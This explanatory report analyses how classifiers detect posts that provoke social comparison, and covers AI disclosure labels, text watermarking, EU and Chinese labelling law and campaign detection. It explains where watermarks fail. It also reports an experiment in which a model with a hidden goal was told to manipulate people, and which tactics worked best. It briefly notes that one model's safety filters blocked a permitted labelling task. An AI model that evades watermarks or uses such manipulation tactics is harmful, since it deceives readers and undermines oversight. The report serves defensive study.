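Given a random post that provokes comparison and a random neutral one, GPT-5 would correctly identify the one that provokes comparison about 67% of the time, and the encoder about 80%. The encoder is better at telling them apart, but it also flags posts more readily. With a threshold high enough to flag only 24.8% of neutral posts, the same share as GPT-5, it would still catch about 69% of posts that provoke comparison.

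One can calculate the same figures for GPT-5's other prompts from the published percentages.

| GPT-5 prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47% | 25% | 0.62 |
| Persona | 43% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Examples | 48% | 26% | 0.60 |
| Cues | 73% | 54% | 0.53 |

The cue prompt mainly lowered GPT-5's threshold for flagging posts. GPT-5 caught many more comparisons but also flagged over half of the neutral posts, and its discrimination (d′) did not improve. Its score still rose because two thirds of the test posts provoke comparison, so flagging more posts gains more than it loses. The cue prompt raised d′ for the other three models, but only to between 0.44 and 0.54. The persona prompt gave GPT-5 its best discrimination, although it looks harmful if one counts only neutralization.

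Neutralization rates alone are a poor guide to which prompt or model is better, because a program that flagged every post would have a rate of zero and still be useless.

### What a flag would be worth in a real feed

In the benchmark, about 80% of the posts that either GPT-5 or the encoder flagged provoked a comparison. As with detectors of AI authorship, that figure depends on how common the target posts are in the sample. The students sought out posts that provoke comparison, and nobody has measured how common these are in an ordinary feed.

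Suppose that they make up 10% of a feed. Among 1,000 posts, 100 then provoke comparison and 900 do not.

| | GPT-5 | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison-provoking posts flagged | 47 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Neutral posts flagged | 223 of 900 | 374 of 900 |
| Total flagged | 270 | 457 |
| Flags that are correct | 17% | 18% |

Both systems flag a comparison-provoking post about twice as often as a neutral one. If one post in ten provokes comparison, a flag from either system raises the probability that a post does so from 10% to about 18%, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. The encoder finds many more of the relevant posts, but its flags are hardly more likely to be correct.

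The encoder's better discrimination becomes useful if the platform raises the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the encoder would flag only about 32 of the 100 relevant posts, along with 45 neutral ones, so about 42% of its flags would be correct. These estimates assume that the scores follow a normal curve.

A manual count by Meta gives a rough idea of how common one kind of distressing content is in teenagers' feeds. Meta's researchers sampled what teenagers saw on Instagram over three months, according to *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Posts that displayed or judged bodies, or dealt with disordered eating, made up 10.5% of what 223 teenagers with frequent body dissatisfaction saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. Meta's existing screening tools, designed to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5%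 of the content Meta considered potentially unsuitable for teenagers.

These mostly concerned images and bodies, so the shares may differ for text that provokes comparison. But if the share were 3.3%, only about 6% of flags by GPT-5 or the encoder would be correct.

Real feeds could also be harder than the benchmark. The students needed only ten neutral posts a day and may have picked clear cases, whereas a feed also contains borderline posts. But some of the flags counted as false would be right for a different reader, because a flag counts as correct only if it matches the reaction of the student who found the post.

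The harm from wrong flags depends on how the platform uses them. Removing flagged posts would mostly punish harmless users. A platform could instead use the flags only to estimate the share of its posts that provoke comparison, correcting for known error rates as researchers do when they estimate the share of AI text. But small errors in those rates could greatly change the estimate. In the example above, GPT-5 flags 27% of the feed. If its false-alarm rate were really 26.8% instead of 24.8%, the corrected estimate would fall from 10% to about 1%.

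### Whether models miss what they can write

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can write posts that provoke comparison but fail to detect them. They base the first conclusion on the 21 posts by GPT-4.1 nano that shifted how 29 readers saw the narrators, and the second on posts that the students found on Xiaohongshu.

The researchers also gave the 21 generated posts to the four prompted classifiers. Qwen3-235B labelled them all correctly, GPT-5 made one mistake, and Qwen3-30B got 71% right. GPT-4.1 nano, which had written the posts, also got them all right, although it had labelled only 47% of the natural posts correctly. Even with so few posts, a perfect score would be unlikely if its true accuracy on generated posts were below about 87%.

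The models therefore recognise comparison when a text makes it obvious but, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, often miss it in natural posts. The experiment does not support the fear that a model could flood a platform with distressing posts that it cannot detect itself, because posts like these 21 would be among the easiest to detect.

Classifiers might miss posts that provoke comparison in less obvious ways. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested how well software detects persuasion in six languages in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* Overtly persuasive texts by models could be easier to detect than human ones, but subtle persuasion by models consistently made detection worse. Nobody has tested whether a model can write posts subtle enough for classifiers to mark as neutral that still provoke comparison.

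Writing enviable posts and detecting them also differ in difficulty, because a model can choose the clearest case it knows when writing but has to judge whatever people post when detecting. The generated posts succeeded if they shifted the average of a group of readers, while a classifier succeeded only if it matched one particular student. Only GPT-4.1 nano did both tasks, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 or Qwen can write such posts.

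The idea of a gap between writing and understanding predates this benchmark. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that models could regularly outperform people at producing text and images but did worse than people at choosing between answers or answering questions about generated content. Researchers more often use the term "generation-verification gap" for the opposite pattern, in which models judge answers better than they produce them, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) explains. Which ability is stronger seems to depend on the task.

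At least three of the six example posts in the third prompt are also among the published examples of generated posts, so the models apparently learned from synthetic posts and then classified natural ones. Both downward examples describe cruel parents, and both neutral examples are about the weather. A model that generalised from these might label anything less extreme as neutral. GPT-4.1 nano labelled more posts neutral with the examples than without them, but Qwen3-30B labelled fewer, so the evidence is mixed. Examples from the training posts would have made the test fairer.

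Examples can also worsen performance for other reasons. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), models were consistently worse at judging how warm or competent a text made people seem when they were given examples.

### What the encoder may have learned

The encoder's lead is also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues divided the posts at random, apparently without keeping each student's posts together. With about 208 posts per student, nearly everyone's choices would appear in both the training and test sets. One student might collect enviable posts mainly about concert tickets, and another might label every exam complaint as a downward comparison. An encoder that learned such habits would do well on the test posts but less well on posts collected by a new reader. Popular posts that several students collected could cause a similar problem.

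*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) measures how much this can matter in datasets where annotators wrote the examples. When the researchers trained models on some annotators' examples and tested them on other people's, accuracy in one dataset fell by up to 23 percentage points. In two other datasets it fell in only about half the cases, by up to 10 points in one and 5 in the other. The students in Hong Kong selected posts rather than writing them, so their habits probably left weaker traces. The encoder would still be ahead of GPT-5 after losing 10 points, but not after losing 23.

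Models may also rely on keywords as a shortcut. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) trained and prompted models to recognise posts from a Reddit community about anxiety, where 69% of posts contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the names of the conditions, scores fell by 9 to 25 points. The drop was largest for a 3-billion-parameter model given further training and smallest for a large commercial model given only instructions. The Xiaohongshu encoder did far better than the topic rule, so it learned more than topics, but Zhao and colleagues did not test which words it relied on.

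### Audience reactions to Arabic posts

A study of Arabic posts avoids some of these problems. Zaghouani, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *FoodReact-AR*, collected 74,241 posts about food insecurity from public Facebook pages. Instead of asking annotators, they used the reactions that readers had clicked, such as "Love", "Haha" and "Sad". They sorted the posts into four groups by the mix of reactions:

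| Group | Typical reactions | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | No dominant reaction | 50% |
| Solidarity | 68% "Love" | 27% |
| Dismissal | 58% "Haha" | 16% |
| Grief | 60% "Sad" | 7% |

The reactions often did not match the tone of the text. News of record agricultural exports in Egypt drew love reactions, while equally sober news of a loan to Tunisia for food and energy drew laughing ones, presumably in derision.

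Fanar, an Arabic language model with 27 billion parameters, had to predict each post's group from its text and information about the page. It recognised 84% of the Grief posts but only 3.4% of the Dismissal posts, most of which it labelled Ambivalent or Solidarity. Distress usually shows in a post's wording, whereas an official announcement contains no sign that readers will laugh at it.

Zaghouani and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that uses only words and short sequences of letters. They tested it on pages not in its training data, so it could not rely on memorising how a particular page's audience reacts. It recognised 60% of the Dismissal posts and 78% of the Grief posts. Words such as "minister", "law" and "government" were among its best predictors of derision. When the researchers trained it on posts from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on later posts from new pages, it still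 recognised 48% of the Dismissal posts.

They attribute Fanar's failure to calibration, meaning that its threshold for the Dismissal label is too high. The published counts can be used to check this. Fanar flagged 3.4% of Dismissal posts and 0.8% of other posts, which gives a d′ of 0.59. The trained classifier flagged 60% and about 18%, which gives a d′ of 1.15. Both values are close to those for the Xiaohongshu posts (0.62 and 1.17), although the languages, platforms and labels differ.

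The trained classifier therefore tells the posts apart better, but most of the difference between 3.4% and 60% comes from the threshold. If the classifier flagged others' posts as rarely as Fanar did, it would recognise only about 10% of the Dismissal posts. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a normal curve because the flags are so rare.

Even showing Fanar the audience's reactions did not help. The researchers compared its labels for 294 posts with and without the percentages of each reaction. Its accuracy was 49% with them and 51% without them, a difference within the range of chance, and it still recognised only 3.8% of the Dismissal posts. Apparently it still based its labels on the tone of the text when it had the reaction data.

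Fanar's safety filters also stopped it from labelling 38% of the 10,000 posts in the main test. They blocked 59% of the Grief posts, so the 84% applies only to the minority that it labelled. A monitoring system with the same filters would miss many of the posts about suffering that it was supposed to find.

The two studies measure different reactions, since a "Haha" comes only from readers who chose to click, and laughing at a ministry is not social comparison. But in both, a model had to predict a reaction that the text does not state, and labels from real readers helped considerably. Predicting readers' reactions is a different skill from recognising an author's feelings. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), language models identified the emotions that authors had reported for their own texts better than human annotators did in nearly every comparison,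 though both made many errors.

### Newer models and models with some training

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5, released in August 2025, with its reasoning set to the minimum. More reasoning might have helped it detect implied comparisons. No one has published XHS-SCoRE scores for the stronger models of 2026.

Evidence from related tasks is mixed. In Huynh and Pham's test, the best commercial model reached an F1 of 0.846 at identifying anxiety posts with instructions alone, slightly ahead of a trained encoder at 0.831. GPT-5.2 did not consistently outperform older models at judging the warmth and competence of people in texts. Neither task requires a model to predict how readers will feel about themselves.

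The broadest recent comparison is Šuppa and Kopčan's *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability for each option, on 46 English test sets from earlier research. With instructions alone, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of them. It did so on only 4 of the 38 test sets where the original method had been trained on the dataset's own labels.

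Šuppa and Kopčan most often attributed the shortfalls to annotators following rules that the label names do not reveal. XHS-SCoRE may have a similar problem, because its neutral label also covers comparisons between equals and each student had her own idea of being better off. Stating such rules improved Jev's results by only 2.5 points on average.

Labelled examples helped much more. With 500 for training and some more for checking, adjusting Jev's probabilities and rewording its questions closed a median of 72% of the gap to the original methods. Further training an open model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%, while encoders trained on the same labels closed 59%.

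The Xiaohongshu results may therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the type of model. The encoders were trained on 8,350 labelled posts, while the prompted models were given six at most. A large model trained on the students' labels might well beat the encoders, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

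## Labels, watermarks and disclosure rules

Software misses many of the posts that lead readers to compare themselves with the author. Anyone who knows how a text was produced can add a disclosure label, a visible notice that AI wrote or altered it, without having to predict readers' reactions. Under the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), labels should inform people that a text is artificial, without indicating whether it is trustworthy.

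A label saying that AI wrote a post can affect whether readers trust the author, engage with the post and are persuaded by it. Researchers measure trust by asking readers to rate the author's honesty or competence, engagement by counting likes, comments and shares, and persuasion by comparing readers' opinions before and after reading. These effects can occur separately. For example, a reader who learns that AI wrote a warning about contaminated tap water may think less of the author and not like the post, but still stop drinking the water.

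Disclosing that AI wrote a text usually lowers trust slightly. It did so for the rewritten news articles, and smokers found health messages a little less credible when they believed AI had written them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but did not change their rating of the advice itself or their intention to use or share it.

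Lowering readers' trust is useful only for posts that deserve less of it. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people who read science posts on social media, which found that an AI label could make false posts more credible and correct ones less credible.

### Fewer likes, especially for emotional posts

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) measured engagement in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants saw Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some content was emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and some was rational, such as an explanation of a product. Sørensen, in the Copenhagen Business School article *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports how much emotional engagement fell compared with the same content labelled human-created.

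| Content | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Rational | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

The labels hurt emotional content nearly twice as much as rational content. Wessel attributes this to people using social media to connect with others and expecting a real person behind an emotional post. Learning about the AI only after seeing the content reduced the effect by about 13 points for AI-enhanced emotional posts. It made no difference for fully generated ones, perhaps because viewers felt deceived.

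These figures probably overstate the effect a label would have in a feed. The comparison posts carried a notice saying a person had made them. Ordinary posts have no such notice, and it may have raised engagement. The experiments also used pictures, so they are indirect evidence about text.

Data from a real platform show a much smaller drop. *Made with AI*, a study in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, compared TikTok posts with and without an AI disclosure. Posts with a disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. Creators who disclose AI may differ from those who don't, but the study also included eight experiments, which avoid this problem. Adding detail to the label may make little difference to engagement. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025),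 105 people found detailed labels on AI images more transparent than basic ones but engaged equally with images carrying either type.

Labels can affect only the readers who notice them, and Wessel told Sørensen that platforms often make them easy to overlook. Wessel added that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels, though many more may have seen them without clicking. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would make its labels much more prominent, placing them directly below the player on standard videos and over the picture on short ones.

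### Why persuasion can stay the same

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes of opinion directly. GPT-4o wrote one message for each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and the researchers corrected factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest.

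Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The study had no control group that read about something else, so some of this rise may come from participants answering the same question twice. That would affect all three groups equally and would not bias the comparison between labels.

Readers who saw the AI label changed their views by 0.1 points more than readers who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Even at the lower end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Readers who saw the AI label changed their views by 1.0 points less than those who saw the human label, but this difference could also be due to chance. The labels did not detectably affect ratings of accuracy or intentions to share. Readers had noticed the labels, since 95% of those told that an AI was the author believed it.

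Older readers were an exception. Among them, the AI label reduced the change in opinion by about 3 points compared with the human label.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than the same arguments with a human label. This seems to contradict the main result, but people were judging the arguments, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of political messages do not necessarily match their effect on opinions.

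It also makes sense that labels affect engagement more than persuasion. A "like" is partly a gesture towards another person, so it loses its point if nobody is there to receive it, whereas the quality of an argument for paying student-athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. The Copenhagen results fit this explanation, because the label did less damage to rational content.

Gallegos and colleagues chose messages based on evidence and expert opinion, and they expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal and human. A label might therefore weaken a moving personal story more than it weakened these messages, but they did not test such a story. None of these experiments measured envy or pity after a labelled text post. The closest evidence is that readers felt more confident of their own ability when they believed AI had written a story or joke.

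Labels can still reduce a post's total influence by limiting its audience. If a platform shows posts with fewer likes to fewer people, a post that loses 7% of its likes might also lose 7% of its readers. A post that would have moved the average opinion of all voters by 0.06 points would then move it by about 0.056, even though it would persuade each reader just as much.

### Posts without a label

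When some posts carry an AI label, readers may assume that the others are authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, mostly about politics, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

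Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09. Seeing these labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but the second figure could be due to chance.

The question also concerned events that readers could imagine checking. It is unknown whether an unlabelled beach post would seem more authentic and make readers more envious.

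### How a text watermark works

A visible label is lost when someone copies only the text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the word choice that software can detect later.

1. Before the model chooses a word, a program combines the preceding word with a secret key, a long number known only to the operator. From these it calculates an apparently random division of the vocabulary into two halves.
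2. It gives the words in one half, the favoured words, a small bonus.
3. The model chooses a word as usual, with slightly changed probabilities.
4. To test a text, anyone with the key recalculates each division and counts the favoured words.

Suppose a model has written "The ferry was" and would continue with "late" 50% of the time, "delayed" 30% and "slow" 20%. The key favours only "delayed", and the bonus doubles its weight from 0.3 to 0.6. The weights now add to 1.3, so the model writes "delayed" 46% of the time, "late" 38% and "slow" 15%. All three sentences are normal English, and no reader would suspect anything. After the next word, the key produces a different division, so the model does not keep favouring the same words.

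A text written without the watermark should contain about half favoured words by chance. For G favoured words among n, the test calculates how far the count lies above half:

z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

The table shows the result for texts in which 60% of the words are favoured. For simplicity, each token counts as a word.

| Length in tokens | Favoured | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
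|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | 1 in 350 |
| 800 | 480 | 5.7 | 1 in 100 million |

At 50 tokens, roughly the length of a short post, this test would wrongly flag about one in ten human posts. A stricter threshold would flag fewer human posts but miss most of the watermarked ones. Detection is even harder when the text is predictable, because a small bonus rarely changes a word that is almost certain, so the text gains no evidence of a watermark.

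Whoever has the key could test an account's posts together instead of one at a time. Twenty watermarked posts of 50 tokens each contain 1,000 tokens, and 600 favoured words among them would give a z-score of 6.3. This works only if the provider watermarks short texts, which the EU code does not call for.

Watermarking is harder to enforce for models with downloadable parameters. In the method above, the program that selects the words adds the watermark. People who run a model themselves control that program, so the developer can supply a watermark but can't make them use it.

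### What the EU requires for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers under the Act. The table draws on the Act, the code and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

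| | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers | Deployers |
| Which text | Generated or altered text in general | Text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
| Main exceptions | Text under 200 tokens (from the code), translations, edits that leave the meaning unchanged | Text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |
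| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |

Under the code, content should normally carry two layers of marking, a watermark and digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file). Plain text pasted into a post can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Bontcheva and colleagues set the limit of 200 tokens because shorter texts often can't carry a watermark with even basic reliability, and they expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

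Signatories to the code must offer a free tool for detecting their marks. But the watermark test is less reliable for plain text, so they may restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader who suspects a post may therefore have no way to check it. The visible label must contain the letters "AI" and appear in a clear position, for example near the headline.

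According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines interpret public interest broadly, including politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to debate. Human review must be substantive, and any material change by AI after approval cancels the exception. The separate rule on deepfakes covers only images, audio and video, so an invented narrator in a text is not a deepfake.

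A company that publishes an AI-written warning about contaminated tap water would thus normally have to label it, unless an editor had properly reviewed it and someone had taken responsibility for it. The beach post would need no label under this rule, because a stranger's holiday is not a matter of public interest. Most posts designed to cause envy or pity would probably also need no label, although the Copenhagen results suggest that labels would matter most for these posts. The Act bans manipulative techniques under a separate rule.

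All these duties apply as of December 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. The extra period for older systems ended on 2 December, as BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that day. Nobody has to label text published before August, but text generated before then and published since needs a label unless an exception applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

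### What China requires

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover far more ordinary posts. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, they require both visible labels and hidden metadata marks on AI-generated text, audio, images and video. They also penalise removing labels and passing off human work as AI-generated.

For text, a provider can put the visible notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable place in between, or display it next to the text. Users who publish generated content must declare it. The measures do not limit this duty to matters of public interest, so the beach post would need a label on Xiaohongshu. Under the main exception, a provider can supply text without a visible label at a user's request. The user agreement must then make the user responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

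Platforms must also check a file's metadata and label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identify it as such. If the metadata contain no such mark but the user declares the use of AI, the platform must label the post as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated content.

Pasted text has no metadata, so the platform has to rely on users to disclose AI use honestly or on its own detection. Detection is error-prone for short posts, perhaps especially Chinese ones. A platform that applied the "suspected" label freely would attach it to many posts written by people, and readers might learn to ignore it.

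### Evidence of compliance

Most public evidence on compliance in the EU consists of commitments to comply. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list does not include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which develops Qwen) or ByteDance (which developed TikTok). The law applies to companies that offer their systems in the EU whether they sign or not, but those that don't sign have to show national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

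A company's signature does not show that its watermark works. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, writes that no existing technique meets all four of the Act's criteria of effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Anyone checking a text's origin currently has to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a system that makes this unnecessary.

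Auditors could measure compliance by having a provider's systems write long texts and testing those texts for the watermark. Checking visible labels would be harder, because an unlabelled post about politics may be legal if an editor reviewed it, and an outsider usually can't tell whether one did.

### Covert campaigns

Someone who runs a hundred fake accounts will not label their posts as AI-written. Labeling rules therefore mostly affect companies and creators who would probably have been fairly honest anyway, and the labels may reduce the number of likes they get.

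The case for watermarks is stronger, because the provider adds them before the operator receives the text. The covert campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered used those companies' own models, and both have signed the code. But many such campaigns consist of short comments, which the code exempts, and an operator can switch to a downloaded model. Watermarks are therefore more likely to help investigators examine long articles from careless operators than to expose a well-run network of accounts.

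Gallegos and colleagues mention purposes for visible labels besides stopping deception, including helping people decide what to read and slowing the spread of AI-generated material. They also recommend measures such as teaching media literacy and showing some AI content to fewer people, because labels alone did not make messages less persuasive.

Incomplete labelling could even help covert operators if readers take the absence of a label as a sign of authenticity. The German experiment allows a rough estimate. If labels cover a share c of AI images, the average change in belief in AI images is

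average change = 0.019 × (1 − c) − 0.091 × c

This is positive when c is below about 17%. With the smaller increase of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, the threshold is about 11%. Both figures assume that the effect stays the same when labels are rare. It probably shrinks, because readers who rarely see a label have little reason to draw conclusions from its absence.

A covert campaign labels none of its content, so that content would receive the full increase in belief. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that even a small increase could matter across a whole platform. But belief in authentic photographs rose at least as much in their experiment, and that is a benefit.

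## Measures by developers, platforms and readers

Labels don't help when authors leave them off, and readers who see a label may still feel envy or pity. Other measures restrict the tools, change what a platform shows or prepare the reader. For each measure, the table lists who would have to act, which of the four claims about affect-calibrated text it addresses, and how far anyone has tested it.

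| Measure | Who must act | Claim it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation tests | Developers | It changes readers | Tested on conversations, not posts |
| Bans on influence campaigns | Developers | Models can produce it | In force, effect unknown |
| Holding back generation prompts | Researchers | Models can produce it | Announced, but the prompts are public |
| Detection of whole campaigns | Platforms | It passes as human | Tested on artificial campaigns |
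| Audits for missed posts | Platforms or outside auditors | Monitoring misses it | Proposed |
| Feed re-ranking | Platforms | It changes readers | Tested on other kinds of post |
| Legal ban on manipulative AI | Providers and users of AI, regulators | It changes readers | In force, reach uncertain |
| Self-affirmation and reflection | Readers | It changes readers | Tested on posts attributed to people |

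### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Developers can measure how strongly a model influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., March 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its model Gemini 3 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts.

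The test separately measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. A tactic can wrong someone even if it fails, but counting tactics does little to predict harm unless the tactics work.

The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Each dealt with one of three subjects: a national policy, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They first stated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one option. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

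Afterwards, participants stated their preference again and could support it with bonus money by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen strategy or paying for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

The table shows how many of the participants who at first leaned the other way changed sides, and how many of all participants committed money.

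| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. On policy, it changed minds, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, it outperformed the cards only when told to manipulate. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

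The researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the share of people who changed sides on policy rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. In health, the same instruction made a clear difference. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects on people.

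Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, but people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that included them. They were more likely to change their minds when the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the judging model classified 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

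Indian participants also reacted differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the test is weak evidence of how readers from other countries, such as China, would react.

Akbulut and colleagues study only a model that talks to the person it influences, which is the main limitation of their work for social-media posts. They explicitly exclude the use of models to write material for influence campaigns. They also count every change of mind, whether it came from a manipulative tactic or a fair argument. A developer who wanted to test for envy or pity would have to replace the conversation with a series of posts and ask readers about their emotions and self-esteem.

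### What the laboratories track and forbid

A developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection, while the developer's usage rules set out what customers may do. The leading laboratories treated persuasion quite differently in the versions of these documents they published by the end of 2025.

| Company | Safety framework | Usage rules |
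|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation as a tracked ability in September 2025 | Forbid passing off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive |
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion as a tracked ability in April 2025 | Forbid manipulation, deception and political campaigning |
| Anthropic | Set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for persuasion | Forbid influence operations |

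OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. When the company removed persuasion, it said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a similar category to its own framework, but its definition concerns models that change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of interactions with them. A model that writes posts for someone else's accounts does not fit that definition well.

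The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces the difference between the companies. All three have signed it, and it requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. This code is separate from the one on labelling.

A framework can delay or restrict a model's release, while usage rules work only if the company notices a violation. A single request seldom reveals one. Someone who asks for a cheerful post about an island may be a travel blogger or the operator of a hundred fake accounts, and the text would be the same. The company has to look for patterns across many requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the campaigns they uncovered. It can't do this for a model that runs on the operator's own computers.

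None of these rules clearly forbids writing envy-provoking posts for an account that its owner runs openly, and a rule that did would probably also forbid ordinary advertising.

### Publishing the prompts

Researchers who study harmful text have to decide how much of their method to publish. Zhao and colleagues warn that people could misuse models to mass-produce posts that manipulate comparison emotions or worsen distress. They say that, to reduce this risk, they limit the release of detailed generation recipes to "what is necessary for scientific transparency".

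Their appendix nevertheless includes the prompts for generating the posts, in Chinese with English translations. Their list of materials for public release also includes prompts and generated posts. It is therefore hard to see what they have withheld, despite the restraint they announced. One could argue that transparency requires this disclosure, since nobody can repeat the experiment exactly without the prompts.

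The additional danger is probably small, because simply asking for an enviable post might work about as well, and anyone determined to cause distress could experiment until they found something that worked.

Zhao and colleagues withhold their collection of real Xiaohongshu posts for two good reasons, the platform's rules and the risk that someone could identify the writers. However, another team would need these labelled posts to train the same encoder, so the published material is more useful for writing emotionally calibrated posts than for detecting them. Sharing the collection with vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement would help correct this imbalance.

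### Detecting campaigns instead of posts

A platform may be able to recognise a campaign even if it cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote a single short post. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) proposes a method in which a supervised encoder scores each message for signs of AI authorship. The method then combines the scores by user, period and topic, and looks for concentrations of machine-like messages.

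Suppose a detector flags 3% of human posts and 80% of machine-written ones, and a campaign publishes 20 machine-written posts on a day when people publish 100,000 of their own. The detector would wrongly flag about 3,000 human posts and correctly flag about 16 of the campaign's. By chance, the number of wrong flags typically varies by about 54 from day to day, so nobody would notice 16 more in the daily total.

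Now suppose that the 20 posts all concern one local election and appear within the same hour, along with 180 human posts on the subject. The same detector, with the same accuracy, flags about 21 of the 200. If people had written them all, it would flag about 6, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The count for that hour is therefore more than six standard deviations above what human posts alone would produce.

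About 5 of the 21 flagged posts would still be by innocent users, so the result justifies an investigation but not automatic bans. The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but they may cluster, for instance when hundreds of supporters paste the same formal appeal from a charity. A platform that checked 10,000 combinations of topic and hour would find about 13 that were at least three standard deviations above average by chance alone, so it would need a stricter threshold.

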